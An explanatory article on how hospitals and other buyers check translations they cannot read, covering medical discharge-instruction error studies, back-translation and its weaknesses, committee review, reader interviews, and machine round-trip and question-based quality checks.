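# How buyers verify translations in languages they do not know

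## Why a buyer cannot judge a translation they cannot read

Checking a translation means finding out whether it carries the meaning of the original. Someone who knows both languages can do this by reading the two texts. But hospitals, courts, publishers and governments regularly pay for translations that nobody on their staff can read, so they rely on indirect checks. Some have a second person translate the text back, or question people who have read the translation. Others count errors against a scoring scheme, run software that predicts quality, trust the translator's certificate and reputation, or pay a bilingual reviewer to grade a sample.

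For example, a hospital (the buyer) might order a Chinese translation of a patient's discharge instructions from an agency (the vendor). The doctor's English instructions on which pills to stop, when to come back and whom to call are the source text, and the agency's Chinese version is the target text. No one on the ward reads Chinese, but someone there has to decide whether to give the translation to the patient.

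The page may contain accuracy errors, which change the meaning, and fluency errors, which make the Chinese read badly. (Researchers usually call accuracy "adequacy".) An accuracy error that could cause serious harm is a critical error. *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019) reports one that doctors rated life-threatening. The English began "Hold the kidney medicine", meaning stop taking it until you have spoken to the kidney doctor. The Chinese translation meant "keep taking it". Such a sentence would not look odd to a Chinese reader. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its severity scale with a more obvious error, in which patients are told to expect "changes in poetry" after surgery instead of changes in "sensation".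 A patient would at least suspect a mistake there, but ward staff who cannot read the translation would not notice either error.

A check on a translation can miss a real error, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging an error that isn't there. False alarms matter in a hospital too, because the patient may then go home with instructions only in English. Elaine Khoong, in UCSF Action Research Center's *Five Questions about Machine Translation, with Elaine Khoong, MD, MS*, cites a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received written discharge instructions in it. She argues that the risk of a bad machine translation should be weighed against the risk of English-only instructions. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means using the translation when it is good enough and rejecting it otherwise.

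### A credence good

Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. Shoppers can inspect clothes before paying, and they find out about a wine by drinking it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer trace this class through the later literature in *The Economics of Credence Goods*.

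Medical treatment and car repair are the usual examples of credence goods, and translation only partly resembles them. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) describes markets in which the customer can tell afterwards whether the repair fixed the problem but not whether all of it was necessary, so the typical fraud is overselling. A hospital buying a translation knows what it needs but cannot tell whether it got it, because a bad page of Chinese looks like a good one to staff who cannot read it. Even if a patient takes the wrong dose and comes back a week later, the ward has several other explanations to check before it suspects the translation. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) use a broader definition that covers both situations: the consumer often cannot verify type or quality even after consumption.

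Chiu and Karni prove that their model market has no equilibrium free of fraud, and field experiments with taxi rides and car repairs have found sellers exploiting ignorant customers. The theorem does not apply directly to translation, since the model concerns unnecessary services and leaves out reputation. But buyers' ignorance does harm even when every vendor is honest. According to ITI (2026), the British translators' institute, clients often mistake a translator's advice to buy a better service for self-interest. When they cannot see how the better service would benefit them, they choose on price. That pushes the market towards what economists call a market for lemons, in which careful work earns no more than careless work and so gradually disappears.

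### Skill, effort and honesty

A bad Chinese translation can come from lack of skill, lack of effort or deliberate distortion. An unskilled translator does not know that "hold" means "stop" in a hospital. A careless translator knows this, but pastes the page into a free translation website and sends the output without checking it. A dishonest translator understands the source and deliberately changes its meaning.

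Lack of skill is the easiest of these to discover in advance, because a translator who cannot handle medical English will also make mistakes on a test piece. The errors also tend to occur in predictable places. Khoong and colleagues found that spelling and grammar mistakes in the English multiplied the odds of an inaccurate machine translation by 2.6, in both Spanish and Chinese. One doctor had typed "low back stain" for "low back strain", and both translations described a mark on the patient's back. Hospital staff who know no Chinese can use that finding by correcting their English before it is translated.

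Translators and agencies tend to put less effort into a translation when they don't expect anyone to check it. The American Translators Association's *The High Cost of Cheap Translation* describes low-bidding agencies that review a translation briefly, or not at all, before forwarding it to the client. It also warns of agencies that "harvest" résumés from the internet. This deceives the buyer about who did the work, though the translation itself may still be an honest attempt.

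Deliberate distortion is the hardest to catch because the translator is skilled and careful, and uses both qualities to hide it. The test piece will be excellent, and so will the rest of the document apart from what the translator chooses to alter. That may be a single sentence, so an average error rate is nearly useless for detecting it. A translator who knows how the buyer checks can put the change where the check will miss it. Even if the buyer finds the change, it can pass for a mistake. Google Translate turned "hold" into "keep taking" without any motive, and a human who did the same on purpose could claim it was a slip. A motive is easier to imagine for distorting a witness statement or a contract than a discharge sheet.

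### How often the page is wrong

Khoong and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 100 sets of emergency-department instructions, containing 647 sentences, into Spanish and Chinese. Bilingual translators translated the results back into English, and clinicians judged whether each sentence had kept its content and what harm a mistranslation might do. They rated 92% of the Spanish sentences and 81% of the Chinese sentences accurate. Fifteen Spanish sentences (2%) and 50 Chinese sentences (8%) could cause clinically significant harm.

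The 8% figure understates the risk to a patient because it counts sentences, and patients receive whole pages. If 50 harmful sentences fall at random across 100 sets of instructions, about four in ten sets will contain at least one. The figure may also be too low, because a second translator reviewed only the sentences that clinicians had judged inaccurate. That review was meant to rule out mistakes made in translating back into English, but it could not catch inaccurate sentences that the clinicians had passed.

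That test used a version of Google Translate from 2019 or earlier. The same San Francisco group has since tested it again alongside ChatGPT-4. In *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, Kong, Fernandez and colleagues found at least 90% of sentences accurate in both Spanish and Chinese, with potential for clinical harm at 6% or below, but results for Russian were worse.

Martos and colleagues found much worse results in Seattle. They compared Microsoft's Azure translator with professional translators on 34 real discharge instructions. Their hospital preferred Azure, a dedicated translation system, to a large language model because it feared invented content. Other professionals, who did not know which version was which, scored the text in 148 short sections. The share of sections with an error that could delay care or cause more serious harm was as follows:

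| Target language | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Whole instructions, machine | Whole instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

More than half of the Chinese instructions translated by human professionals contained at least one error of this kind. Only one translator scored each section, so strict grading may explain some of these errors. Still, hiring a professional does not guarantee a hospital an error-free translation.

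Large language models do better, though researchers disagree about how much better in Chinese. For *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) had linguists, clinicians and family caregivers compare GPT-4o with professional translators in six languages. The raters generally scored GPT-4o's Chinese lower and preferred it to the alternatives only 13.6% of the time. After a linguist corrected the machine's Chinese, its overall quality matched the professional version, and the job took 7 minutes instead of 19. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026) found both GPT-4o and Google Translate "non-inferior" to professionals in Chinese on every measure. Clinically significant errors were about as frequent from each source, and the interpreters who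 scored the translations often mistook machine output for professional work.

The studies conflict partly because they define "non-inferior" differently. The 2026 trial allowed the machine to trail by up to half a point on a five-point scale, so a translation can be reliably a little worse, as Brewster and colleagues found, and still pass. Martos and colleagues allowed only 0.2. However, their Chinese results would also have failed the looser test, so the choice of system must explain some of the difference between the studies. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, interpreters scoring real consultations gave ChatGPT a median of 5 out of 6 for accuracy and Google Translate 2. A ward that receives a page from an agency usually does not know which tool, if any, produced it.

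All these studies tested models that have since been replaced, and current error rates for Spanish and Chinese are probably lower. Less common languages are more worrying. Jue (2026), an emergency physician in Seattle, had hospital translators read machine output in Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali, and they found nonsense phrases and made-up words from both ChatGPT and Google Translate. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found no potentially harmful errors from ChatGPT-4 in Albanian, Portuguese or Vietnamese, but it tested only four instructions. None of these studies measures the rate of deliberate distortion, because graders score the text and not the translator's motives.

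### What people do when they cannot tell

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, watched 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington use translations, some of them flawed, to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps and find something she had lost. Each visitor saw four Spanish messages with English translations. For each message, they rated the translation, picked which of two photographs matched the message, said how confident they were, and then learned whether they had picked correctly. The first and last translations were sound. The middle two contained one of three types of error, depending on the visitor's group: clumsy English that left the answer clear, a change of meaning that did not affect the answer, or a change of meaning that pointed to the wrong photograph. In one message, the woman had stepped on letters and signs in many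 languages, but the translation had "write" for "stepped on", which suggested a wall of handwritten notes instead of a decorated floor.

Visitors with high Spanish proficiency (36 people) noticed every type of error, and their choices were no worse for it. Those with some Spanish (353) noticed the clumsy English but neither type of meaning change. Those with none (63) noticed no errors, not even the clumsy English, which native English speakers had spotted easily when the researchers tested the materials. In the fitted model, the odds of a correct choice were about a ninth as high when the translation pointed to the wrong choice as when it was sound, and this drop occurred among visitors with little or no Spanish.

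Confidence did not vary with the type of error, and people who were being misled felt about as sure as people who were not. Less proficient visitors were less confident overall, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that they relied on the translation mainly because they did not know what else to do. Some began comparing the Spanish with the English after losing points for a wrong answer, but this did not help.

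The task forced everyone to pick a photograph, so it could not show whether people would have refused a translation if allowed to. Museum visitors looking for an imaginary lost object are also in a very different situation from a hospital. But the hospital is worse placed to judge a translation in two ways. It can read only the source text, so it cannot notice even clumsy phrasing, whereas the visitors could read the target text. The visitors also found out immediately when they were wrong, which the hospital does not.

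Clinicians know they cannot judge translations in languages they do not read. Deng, Mehandru and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 of them for *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation*. One surgeon used Google Translate only for Spanish, because she could check the result. A family physician used it for rarer languages "out of sheer desperation" when no interpreter answered at six in the morning. With human interpreters, clinicians watched the patient's face and noted how long the interpreter talked. Written translations provide no such cues. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) asked 65 physicians who could not read Chinese whether they would hand over Chinese discharge sentences.

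### What the ward can check without any Chinese

A buyer can check some things without knowing the language. NAATI's *Quality assurance* (2026), from the body that certifies translators in Australia, tells buyers to compare the length of the two texts, count paragraphs, bullet points and headings, match the numbers, and look for stray symbols such as question marks in boxes. It also warns about a price far below the other quotes, or 160,000 words delivered in 24 hours. Thomas (2025), in *Translation Quality Handbook*, written for the City of Philadelphia, also covers names, addresses, units, text cut off by a margin and links that do not work. For Chinese, he shows what a paragraph looks like when someone has mixed two typefaces, and how Simplified characters differ from Traditional ones, so that a buyer can at least ask which the patient reads.

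These checks take a few minutes and catch faults, mostly careless ones such as a dropped paragraph, a mistyped phone number, or characters mangled by the hospital's own printer. They work less well for Chinese than for Spanish. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the ward cannot compare word counts by eye, and foreign names and drug names usually appear in Chinese characters, where an English reader cannot match them. Thomas suggests keeping an agency's English name beside the translated one so that readers can search for it. Doing the same with drug names would give the ward something to check.

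The errors that hurt patients mostly leave the text looking the same. Swapping "hold" and "keep taking", for example, changes no numbers or line breaks and barely affects the length. Another sentence from Khoong and colleagues listed ibuprofen, Valium and lidocaine patches with their doses and hours. The Chinese translation kept every number, so a nurse checking them would have found them all. But it changed "inflammation" to "infection" and left out "Valium", telling the patient to "take 5 mg muscle spasm" every eight hours.

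The checks also do little to catch a careless or dishonest vendor. Machine translation normally keeps digits and paragraph breaks, so an agency that pastes in the source and sends back the output will usually pass, and a translator who meant to mislead would have no reason to change either. NAATI itself limits the method to "surface-level issues" and tells buyers to have a second translator review all health information. As a certifying body, it has an interest in giving that advice, but judging by the kidney medicine case, the advice is right.

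## Back-translation by a second translator

Ward staff who cannot read the Chinese version of their discharge instructions can pay a second translator to translate it back into English. A doctor can then compare the two English texts without knowing Chinese. Khoong and colleagues used this method to find that "hold the kidney medicine" had come back as "keep taking the kidney medicine".

Unlike counting bullet points, back-translation checks meaning. But the buyer still judges only the second translator's English version of the target text, and that translator can introduce mistakes or smooth over existing ones without the buyer knowing.

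### How the procedure works

A second translator, who has not seen the original, translates the forward translation (the one the buyer intends to use) back into the source language. Someone then compares the back-translation with the original and marks each place where the meaning seems to differ. That person needs to know only the source language, so a doctor or a researcher can do it. The translators discuss each marked place and decide whether the forward translation is wrong, the back-translation is wrong, or only the wording differs. The first translator corrects any errors in the forward translation, and in careful projects the corrected sentences are back-translated again.

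The second translator must not see the original because it may influence how they read the translation. For example, a translator who knows that the English said "hold" may read that meaning into an ambiguous Chinese verb. Discussing mismatches is just as necessary, since a mismatch does not show which translator caused it. The translation agency LangPro warns in its guide for clients, *back translation the pros and cons*, that finding out usually means talking to both translators, which takes "time and diplomacy".

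The psychologist Richard Brislin made back-translation standard, though he did not invent it. For *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (1970), he had 94 bilingual students at the University of Guam, who covered ten languages between them, translate or back-translate six essays on three subjects and at two levels of difficulty. He tried five ways of deciding whether a translation was equivalent to its original. In one, raters who needed to know only English listed differences in meaning between the original and the back-translation. In another, people followed translated instructions for making a picture from blue and green paper, and Brislin counted their mistakes. He concluded that researchers can show that a translation works by studying how people respond to both versions, which requires much more than matching English texts.

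Brislin also gave three reasons why the English texts might match even though the translation between them was bad. Both translators might habitually swap two words that are not really equivalent, such as "friend" and the Spanish *amigo*. The back-translator might make sense of a poor translation. Or the forward translator might keep the grammar of the English, which makes back-translation easy but produces a text that is useless to people who know only the target language. Much of the later criticism adds examples of these problems.

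Back-translation is now most common for questionnaires and tests, where a changed question can spoil a comparison between countries. *A Theoretical Framework for Back-Translation as a Quality Assessment Tool* (Tyupa, 2011) lists cross-cultural psychology, international marketing, educational assessment and nursing research among the fields that use it. *Back-translation practices in organizational research* (Klotz, Swider and Kwon, 2023) calls it the dominant procedure in organisational psychology. According to *Reviewing Translated Scales* (Bennett, 2022), a 2005 task force made it the fourth of ten steps in translating the questionnaires on which patients in drug trials report their own health. Ethics committees often require it, according to a translator quoted in *Don't fix bad translations* (Bundgaard and Brøgger, 2018). The same paper cites a 2015 online poll in which half of 1,301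 translators said they had been asked for a back-translation. *A checklist for translating and adapting questionnaires (CTAQ) in healthcare research* (2025) still recommends it.

Guidelines disagree about what the second translator should produce. Bundgaard and Brøgger want a literal back-translation that is awkward wherever the target text is awkward, because its purpose is to document that text. ICON, a company that runs drug trials, tells its back-translators that the result need not be polished and asks them to note any errors. The World Health Organization's guideline asks for equivalent concepts rather than equivalent wording, and the 2025 checklist prefers a readable translation to a word-for-word one. A literal back-translation exposes more errors than a readable one, but it also causes more false alarms because it shows many harmless differences in how the two languages build sentences.

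### What comes back

The organisers of the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey used back-translation to check their questionnaires. *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations* (Behr and Hanke, 2019) gives three examples from the survey. In one, an English question mentioned charities, "e.g. fundraising, campaigning". The German translator wrote *Wahlkampf*, which means "election campaign", for the last word, and it came back as "election campaigning". An English reader who knows no German can see from the back-translation that something went wrong.

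In another question, the German translation of "I have felt downhearted and depressed" used *depressiv*, which suggests the illness more than the mood. The back-translation, "I've felt low and depressed", didn't reveal the error because English uses "depressed" for both. Garbutt (2024), in an article for language professionals, repeats a similar example from Behr. A translator turned "care services" into *Pflegedienste*, which refers to care of the sick or elderly and would be wrong in a survey about childcare, but the back-translation was still "care services".

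The back-translators did nothing wrong in either case. Back-translators can also hide an error by correcting it, as a good translator ordinarily would. *Don't fix bad translations* describes a patient questionnaire that one of its authors was asked to translate from Danish into English, with no other instructions. The Danish contained an error equivalent to "whether the information was credibility". A translator who did not recognise the job as a back-translation would have written correct English there, and the client would never have learned that patients were going to read faulty Danish.

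Bennett, who translates from Portuguese, describes a less obvious case of a back-translator correcting an error. The English original mentioned the "onset" of a disease. The forward translator wrote *surgimento*, "appearance", which is not the medical term, but the back-translator wrote "onset", so the two English texts matched exactly. Bennett says the mistake would not have confused anyone badly. A back-translator could, however, hide a more serious one in the same way.

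Back-translation can also make harmless rewording look like an error. "A club, society or an association not related to your work" came back as "an association, a collective or a federation (without any connection to the professional activity)", which Behr and Hanke class as a false alarm. Deliberate improvements can also look like errors to someone comparing the English texts. The Portuguese version of a widely used American health questionnaire replaces bowling and golf, which are not common in Portugal, with cycling and swimming.

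A false alarm can even make a translation worse. In *Questionnaires on Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Among Health Care Students* (2026), a French team judged 195 of 201 back-translated expressions equivalent to the originals and revised the other six. One of the originals read "Would you benefit from more training to", and the team glossed its French version as "Could you benefit from further training for". The back-translator instead wrote a question about whether the respondent thought more in-depth training was necessary. After discussing the mismatch with the back-translator, the team changed the French to a question about whether training was necessary. Judging by these glosses, the first French version was closer to the original, so the back-translator had introduced the change in meaning and the team's "correction" put it into the questionnaire.

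### An example with numbers

Suppose a translation has 100 sentences and 8 are bad, about the rate of potentially harmful sentences that Khoong and colleagues found in Chinese translations. Suppose also that the comparison flags 60% of the bad sentences and 15% of the good ones, two rates invented for this example.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sentences | 4.8 | 3.2 | 8 |
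| Good sentences | 13.8 | 78.2 | 92 |
| Total | 18.6 | 81.4 | 100 |

The check flags about 19 sentences, of which about 5 contain real errors and 14 are false alarms, so roughly one flag in four is correct. About 3 of the 81 unflagged sentences are still bad. That is 4%, about half the error rate in the whole text, but someone has to discuss the 19 flagged sentences with the translators.

Real discharge instructions are shorter, and the ones Khoong and colleagues tested averaged six or seven sentences. If errors and flags fall at random, only about a quarter of such sheets would come back with no flags, and nearly a quarter of those would still contain a bad sentence, so a ward could not assume that a sheet was safe because the check found no differences.

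Much depends on the 60% detection rate. If the back-translator polishes the English and the comparison flags only 30% of the bad sentences, nearly 7% of the unflagged sentences are bad, and the buyer has gained very little. If a better forward translator gets only one sentence in 100 wrong, a comparison with the 60% rate will probably find that error, but it will also raise about 15 false alarms. After a few such rounds, the buyer may well stop taking flags seriously.

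### Testing the check

Behr (2017), in *Assessing the use of back translation*, used the records of the 2012 European survey to evaluate the method. She had additional people repeat the comparison between the original and the back-translation, and they did not consistently flag the same problems as the official check. The result depends on who does the comparing, even when both English texts stay the same. She then compared the official results with checks by native speakers, who read the actual translations that respondents would see. Back-translation had uncovered some problems, but it had also raised quite a few false alarms and, more importantly in her view, missed many problems. Native speakers make mistakes too, so this comparison does not give the true share of problems that back-translation missed.

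Bennett looked at the Portuguese version of the 36-item health survey, which had been approved after two forward translations, two back-translations, a comparison and a pilot test. A medical translator who read the approved text counted more than 30 errors, including wrong punctuation, wrong tenses and constructions copied from English. For example, patients rating their health could choose *fraca*, which means "weak", where Portuguese speakers would say *má*, "bad". Comparing the English texts would not reveal this error, because "weak" is close in meaning to the original "poor".

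Another error should have been easy to catch. "How much of the time" had become *quanto tempo* ("how long"), and it came back as "how long" when Bennett had the questionnaire back-translated again. So either the original team's back-translator repaired the phrase, or the team overlooked the difference when they compared the texts. Bennett examined only one questionnaire, which she chose because the Portuguese had struck her as awkward when she was a patient, and many of the errors would not change anyone's answer. Still, her study shows how many errors can remain in a text after two back-translations.

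A more recent Portuguese project had a similar result. Gregório, Teixeira and colleagues (2025), in *Translation, Cultural Adaptation, and Validation of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards*, translated 44 criteria for judging leaflets and tools that help patients choose a treatment. Two translators who had not seen the original translated the Portuguese back into English. A committee compared the results with the original, found no discrepancies and changed nothing. Ten Portuguese experts then read the translation. Five criteria were unclear to at least two experts, and 11, including some of those five, received a low relevance score from at least one. The panel revised them.

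Not all of these were translation errors that the back-translators had missed. The experts found one criterion unclear in English too, and the team asked its original authors what it meant. Gregório and colleagues state that the revisions did not change the meaning. Their translation may already have been accurate when it reached the back-translators, since translators and researchers had met and replaced several over-literal terms. If so, back-translation confirmed that the translation was accurate but did not make it clearer.

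Only an experiment can separate the effect of back-translation from the effect of the people involved. In *Cross-cultural adaption of the Health Education Impact Questionnaire*, Epstein, Osborne and colleagues (2015) made four French versions of an English questionnaire, using back-translation, expert committee review, both or neither. They randomly assigned the versions to 1,168 people with rheumatoid arthritis, 2,368 with chronic kidney failure and 538 with diabetes. Fifteen bilingual judges also compared the quality of the versions with the original.

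The judges ranked the committee-reviewed versions best (p = 0.0026). The errors concerned style, intensity, frequency or time frame, breadth, and meaning. Epstein and colleagues conclude that back-translation has a "moderate impact", whereas an expert committee helps make the content accurate.

In the patients' answers, however, the questions were equally consistent with one another in all four versions, and scores from different versions were comparable. The French versions matched the English original less closely than they matched each other. Each question was about as strongly related to what it was supposed to measure in French as in English, but people at the same underlying level gave different average answers in the two languages. Back-translation did not remove that difference, though it may come from the patients rather than the wording.

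This is reassuring for a researcher who averages thousands of answers, because a questionnaire usually asks about the same thing in several ways, so one clumsily translated question does little damage. It is much less reassuring for a hospital, whose discharge sheets give an instruction such as whether to stop a kidney medicine only once.

### Passing without a good translation

Bundgaard and Brøgger analysed what translators wrote to each other about back-translation in 18 discussions on two online forums, with posts from 2003 to 2016. The translators were not answering a researcher's questions, so they had little reason to be tactful. However, the study covers only people who post on forums, and many of the quotations come from two long discussions, so it shows that certain practices exist but not how common they are.

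One translator noticed that colleagues who expected a back-translation stopped trying to write well and translated literally, even when the result sounded unnatural or meant nothing. Another said he might make his own translation easier to translate back. He did not think this was always bad, because it would remove some real problems, but admitted that it "dilutes the effectiveness" of the check.

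Translators who have had to defend many harmless differences between a back-translation and the original soon learn to avoid them, even if they have no intention of cheating. Bennett gives an example that may have come about this way. A forward translator rendered "self-care" as *cuidados próprios*, literally "own care", which Portuguese speakers do not normally say. The back-translation was "self-care", which matched the original exactly. The usual phrase, *cuidados pessoais*, might have come back as "personal care" and led to a query.

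Steve Dept, whose company cApStAn checks translated tests, makes the same complaint in *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in a translated test* (2020). He writes that literal translations score well in back-translation but often make bad test questions. He imagines a language in which the word for "hexagon" means "six-sided figure". In that language, the question "How many sides does a hexagon have?" contains its own answer, but back-translation might only confirm that the translation is correct. Because English has one word for "you", a back-translation into English will also not show whether the translator addressed the reader formally or informally. Dept sells an alternative service, but anyone who knows a language with two words for "you" can confirm this last point.

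Back-translators improve what they receive. One forum member said that he tended to produce good English from bad Spanish and could only leave a note saying that the Spanish was worse than it looked. A colleague replied that his duty was to make the English as incomprehensible as the Spanish. Some clients cause the problem by concealing that the job is a back-translation, perhaps hoping for an unbiased result. The translator then writes the best text possible, as translators normally do.

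Other clients asked for back-translations to be changed to match the original. One translator reported a client who complained repeatedly that the words were not exactly the same and at first wanted them changed. Another translator's client, through an agency, demanded the same terms as the original. Both translators refused, and one explained that the change would not improve the forward translation. Bundgaard and Brøgger attribute such requests to clients not knowing what a back-translation is for. But if a translator agreed, the client would have two matching English texts, and an ethics committee could not tell from the file that the back-translation had been altered.

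Agreement between the texts can also become a formal target. *Translation, cultural adaptation and validation of the Chinese Multimorbidity Treatment Burden Questionnaire (C-MTBQ)* reports minor revisions that continued until the back-translation and the original were more than 90% consistent in meaning. The study had sensible safeguards, including two back-translators and a review by the questionnaire's original author, and nothing suggests that anyone gamed the figure. But a translator can reach 90% by correcting the Chinese or by making it more literal, and the percentage doesn't show which happened.

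LangPro recommends using the same provider for both directions, because two agencies are harder to reconcile when they disagree. This is convenient, but a company that does both translations wants them to match. An independent second translator matters most when the first one is dishonest. To deceive an independent back-translator, the first translator has to find wording that misleads the Chinese reader but still comes back as innocent English. *Pflegedienste* shows that such wording exists. It would be much harder to find for a crude lie, such as changing "stop taking" to "keep taking", so an independent back-translation is a reasonable defence against lies of that kind. An agency that supplies both translations can write whatever English the buyer expects.

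Some translators on the forums defended back-translation. One called it "tremendously useful" for clients who know its limits. Another had seen it pick up errors in the translation that more traditional checks had missed, and even errors in the original "that had gotten past everyone". This is plausible because a back-translator has to work out what each sentence means from the Chinese alone. A reviewer who reads the English and the Chinese side by side already knows what the Chinese is meant to say and may read that meaning into it.

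These are anecdotes, some of them from people who earn their living from back-translation. One translator who thought the method worked badly called it "easy money". Critics on the same forums replied that having a couple of native speakers check the translation would be at least as good, and one thought it would also be cheaper. Bundgaard and Brøgger wanted someone to test that directly.

The defence applies only to back-translators who know what the job is, work without the original and report problems in notes. The notes matter because back-translators can use them to report problems that the English cannot show, such as a wrong register or a word that nobody uses. The buyer would have learned about both *surgimento* and *fraca* if the back-translator had added a comment. But a buyer who relies on the notes is trusting a bilingual person's opinion of the target text instead of comparing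 two English texts themselves.

### Committees and interviews with readers

Survey researchers who dislike back-translation mostly want bilingual people to discuss the target text directly. Behr (2023) describes the approach developed for the European Social Survey in *Fragebogenübersetzungen in der Sozialforschung*. Two translators separately translate the same original, then meet with people who know the subject, the study and questionnaire design. The group goes through the two versions line by line and may choose one, combine them or write a third. Someone with authority settles any open questions. The team also tests the result on readers and records its decisions throughout the process.

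Comparing two translations makes it easier to notice choices that would be missed in one. For a survey that asked "Do you currently have a partner?", one Turkish translator used a word for a husband or wife, and the other wrote "someone you are together with". When the team compared the two, they noticed that the first would exclude unmarried couples, and chose the second. A back-translator given only the first might well have written "partner", and the team would then not have seen the problem.

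A back-translation can show that a sentence is wrong but not how to fix it, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' Trust Magazine. A committee has alternative translations to compare. For example, two translators put "find yourself thinking about work" into German as phrases meaning "catch yourself thinking about your work" and "cannot switch off". The team used neither and instead wrote a plain question about how often people think about their job in their free time.

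Committee members can still all miss the same problem, since they are usually better educated than the readers and know what the question is for. Cognitive interviews, which medical researchers call cognitive debriefing, are meant to catch such problems. An interviewer gives the translation to a few people from the target group and asks what they think a word means or how they arrived at an answer.

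Behr describes an American tobacco survey that asked how easy it was for minors to buy cigarettes "in your community". Vietnamese readers tended to take "community" to mean Vietnamese people in general. Back-translation would probably have returned "community" and not revealed the problem. The final version asked about "the area where you are now living". In Korean interviews, people misunderstood "last" in a question about the year someone last got married, so the researchers deleted the word and added an instruction.

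Interviews miss some errors too. Readers do not see the original, so they cannot tell when a clear sentence says the wrong thing. Someone who knows the intended meaning has to compare it with what the readers report. Readers also overlook mistakes that they make themselves. Bennett found a redundant phrase in the Portuguese health survey, roughly "one year ago ago", and suspected that the pilot group had let it pass because people increasingly say it. A word that is normal in Mexico may be strange in Peru, so for a Spanish questionnaire in the United States, researchers interviewed 20 people from eight Latin American countries.

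The main obstacle is cost. According to *The Linguist* (2024), the magazine of a British professional body for linguists, researchers generally use the full team procedure only for large international studies such as the OECD's PISA tests of school students. Behr mentions cheaper forms, in which several translators divide the text or one person translates and several review. *Forward and back is not enough* describes a project on children's sleep questionnaires in which a native Spanish speaker who had worked with the local Mexican American community revised the professional translations. Another team member then translated new and adapted items back into English.

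Back-translation also requires a second translator, so cost does not fully explain why it survives. Dept thinks it lasts because it gives the people who wrote a test "an illusory sense of control". Some of that control is real, because a doctor who reads "keep taking the kidney medicine" in a back-translation can stop the sheet from going out. With a committee, the doctor would have to take its word that the Chinese is right. But the doctor could also judge the translation from an interview in which an interpreter asked a Chinese reader what the sheet told them to do about the kidney medicine and reported the answer in English.

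## Machine back-translation and comprehension questions

A doctor with no second translator can paste the Chinese discharge sheet into Google Translate and compare the result with the original English, as she would with a human back-translation. This takes seconds and is free, so a ward could do it for every sheet. According to Mehandru and colleagues, people who use machine translation routinely back-translate this way, perhaps because translation websites let them switch direction with one click.

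Machine translation researchers have long criticised back-translation because the software can add errors when it translates the text back, or hide errors in the first translation. A newer method still translates the text back, but uses a language model to generate questions about it, so that a doctor checking the translation compares short answers instead of whole sentences.

### Two translations in one test

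Researchers call translating out and back a round trip. According to *SemMT* (2020), a paper on testing translation software, a round trip tests two systems, so when a sentence comes back wrong it is unclear which one failed. Suppose software gets 8 sentences in 100 wrong going into Chinese and, independently, 8 in 100 wrong coming back. The doctor will see about 15 sentences whose meaning has changed, and about half of those will be correct in Chinese. A human back-translator could discuss each one with her, but Google Translate only returns a sentence.

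That sum assumes that every error in the Chinese shows up in the English. Some will not, because a system may pair the same words wrongly in both directions. Suppose it translates "discharge", as in leaving hospital, with the Chinese word for an electrical discharge. The Chinese word comes back as "discharge", and the English looks perfect. Brislin warned of the same problem with human translators who share a habit. It is probably more likely when one program translates both ways, because it was usually trained on the same texts for both directions. Using a different company's software for the back-translation should help, although the two programs may have been trained on much of the same material.

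Older statistical systems could also pass a back-translation check by copying. If the software left an English word untranslated, the word came back unchanged and the round trip looked perfect. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, argue that modern neural systems lack this flaw, and cite *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (2020) in support. In any case, ward staff can spot English words on a Chinese page, though they might overlook them on a Spanish one.

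When a doctor asks a chatbot to translate her English into Chinese and then back into English in the same conversation, the chatbot still has her original, like a back-translator who has read the source. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark that scores language models on round-trip translation in 29 languages, avoids this problem by having each model translate back in a separate request with no context.

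Recent models may be better at back-translation than many people are. Skorobogat and colleagues found that leading models, when told to translate faithfully, reproduced awkward phrasing instead of tidying it up, which is what Bundgaard and Brøgger wanted from human back-translators. Ranking models by their round-trip scores also gave almost the same order as user ratings on a public site (a correlation of 0.94). But that correlation comes from six versions of three models, each averaged over many passages. It shows that round trips can rank systems, which is much easier than telling whether one sentence about a kidney medicine is right. Scores also fell sharply for less common languages, with some open models dropping from above 88 out of 100 on widely spoken languages to below 50 on rarer ones. For a Somali sheet, the doctor would therefore be comparing her English with the result of two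 poor translations.

### Asking questions about the text

Comparing two English texts is tedious, and harmless rewording distracts from real errors. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, tried to narrow the comparison to facts. Their system works in five steps:

1. A language model lists the separate facts in an English sentence, and another program discards any that contradict the sentence.
2. A language model writes questions about those facts, between three and four per sentence on average.
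3. Google Translate turns the target text back into English.
4. The model answers every question twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation.
5. A program measures how similar each pair of answers is, for example by how many words they share, and averages the results.

For "Hold the kidney medicine", a useful question would be "What should the patient do with the kidney medicine?" The answer from the original is "hold it" and the answer from the back-translation is "keep taking it", a difference that is hard to overlook. Asking which medicine the patient should hold would get the answer "the kidney medicine" both times and would not reveal the error.

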